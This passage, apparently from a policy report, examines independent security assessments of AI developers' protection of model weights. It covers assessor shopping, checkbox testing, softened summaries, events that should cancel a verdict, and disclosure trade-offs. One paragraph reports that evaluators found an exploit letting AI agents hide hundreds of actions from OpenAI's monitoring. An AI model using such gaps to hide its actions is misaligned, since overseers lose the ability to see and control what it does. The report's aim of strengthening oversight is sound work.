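An opinion can be accurate about what the assessor examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one goes unchecked. Auditors may also find a product secure but miss weak protection around the stored weights. Some standards allow a narrow scope. In a SOC 2 examination, management may choose to "carve out" a supplier's services, according to the American accountants' institute AICPA (2022), but the institute's separate examination of a company's cybersecurity risk management must also cover controls run by third parties. Readers should be suspicious if a report names a product but doesn't list the systems that hold its weights.

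A developer can also shop for a lenient assessor. Suppose its defences are weak and it privately hires three firms, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving them. There is about a 49 per cent chance that at least one firm will approve, and the developer can publish only that result. A sudden change of assessor is a warning sign, but outsiders may never hear about the firms the developer dropped. The developer should therefore disclose every assessment it started in the past two years, including those it stopped. Registering the questions and pass criteria before each assessment would also make an abandoned one easier to spot.

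Checkbox testing is another danger. A likely sign is a report that counts completed controls but describes no attempted break-in, refused transfer or exception. Assessors can make checkbox compliance harder for developers by keeping the goal fixed and changing the tests.

A developer may also soften the findings in the public version. Larkmoor could announce that "independent experts attacked our systems for four months and did not reach our model weights". This would be true but would omit the eight days and partner C. Readers should look for the scope, the exceptions and the assessor's own wording. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that any summary is fair. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results.

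A verdict can look better than the evidence supports when it relies on repairs that nobody has retested. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The two evaluators had not checked OpenAI's repairs. If a report says a company has "addressed" a weakness, readers should look for when the repair was retested and who did it.

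### What cancels a verdict

A verdict can be out of date by the time readers first see it. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was expanding it during their work. They published their summary on 22 October, three months later.

Larkmoor's opinion expires seven months after the date it describes because criminals may have AI tools as good as the testers' by the end of January 2028. Open models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones. Some events should cancel all or part of the opinion sooner.

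| Event | What comes into doubt | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| New data centre | Physical security and the list of copies | Excludes the site until an inspection |
| New cloud partner | Staff, contracts and routes out | Excludes the partner until an inspection |
| Changed access rules | Who can read the weights | Checks the new permissions and suspends the opinion if the change exceeds an agreed limit |
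| Serious incident | The failed control and everything that depends on it | Suspends the opinion until the cause is clear |
| Jump in attackers' tools | The red team's result | Repeats the attack with the new tools |

If Larkmoor keeps weights at an excluded site, its claim about "any system" becomes unverified, even if the opinion on its other sites still holds.

The parties should agree in advance on how large a change triggers a new review. Larkmoor and its assessor might choose a 10 per cent rise in the number of people with access. For attackers' tools, they could name a public test and the score that would trigger a review.

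A recent release shows why judgement is still necessary. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Independent checks of these figures are limited, and only vetted customers can use the model. Cancelling every earlier verdict because of this release would be hasty. But an assessor whose client runs its weight servers on Linux should check that the client has installed the resulting updates, and plan a new test attack before criminals have similar tools.

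Brundage and colleagues would base how often something is checked on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and the overall state of security, once or twice a year. Major changes and incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change in minutes. Certificates would lose their status automatically when an important assumption stopped being true.

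Larkmoor needs all three kinds of check. With automatic monitoring, the assessor could learn within minutes that someone had raised the limit on outgoing data, provided the alert went to the assessor as well as to Larkmoor. A review could then establish why. But monitoring can miss a new way of tricking the help desk, so the testers still have to return and look for attack routes nobody has listed.

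Automated attacks may make frequent tests cheaper. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons on its biology classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bug bounties took weeks or months. Those tests concerned misuse, not theft, so before relying on a similar system, a developer would have to show that it could find routes to the developer's model weights.

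Security improvements can also make a verdict out of date. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security upgrades by 1 July 2027. A verdict issued before then may later overstate weaknesses that the upgrades have fixed, and it can't cover mistakes that they introduce.

Someone has to pay for this continuing work. Under the IAASB standard, assessors must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed their report, but they have no duty to keep checking after its date, so the contract should add one. Readers also need to know when a verdict has lapsed, or the developer could keep quoting it. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-run certificate that includes a public register, plans for correcting faults, and suspension or loss of the certificate.

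### What to publish

The case for fuller disclosure is strong. Outsiders can't judge a verdict without knowing what the assessor tested, and they can't compare two developers whose summaries omit different facts. Other companies could learn from the weaknesses the assessor found, and a developer that expects publicity has more reason to fix its own. Disclosure also lets experts criticise a careless assessor.

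There are also serious arguments against full publication. A detailed account of how the testers entered Larkmoor's research system could help a gang repeat the attack, and some weaknesses take months to repair. Naming partner C would reveal to criminals which systems nobody had inspected. Developers might also respond to full publication by agreeing only to easy tests.

A developer can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the basic facts about a test, as suggested earlier, but not the method. Larkmoor could publish those facts with its five-sentence opinion, replacing "partner C" with "one of three cloud partners", and withhold the testers' route, the alarm settings and the location of each copy. Readers may still guess the partner if Larkmoor has announced all three, but hiding the refusal altogether would mislead them about the claim. If the research system is still vulnerable, the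 assessor can delay publishing that detail for a fixed period and state that the summary omits an unrepaired weakness.

When the verdict is "not testable", a page of completed tests in the public summary could easily look like a pass. Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination* describes an accounting rule under which an auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. Security readers do need to know what the assessor tried, so the assessor should state the refusal and the lack of an opinion in the summary's first sentence and move the tests to an annex.
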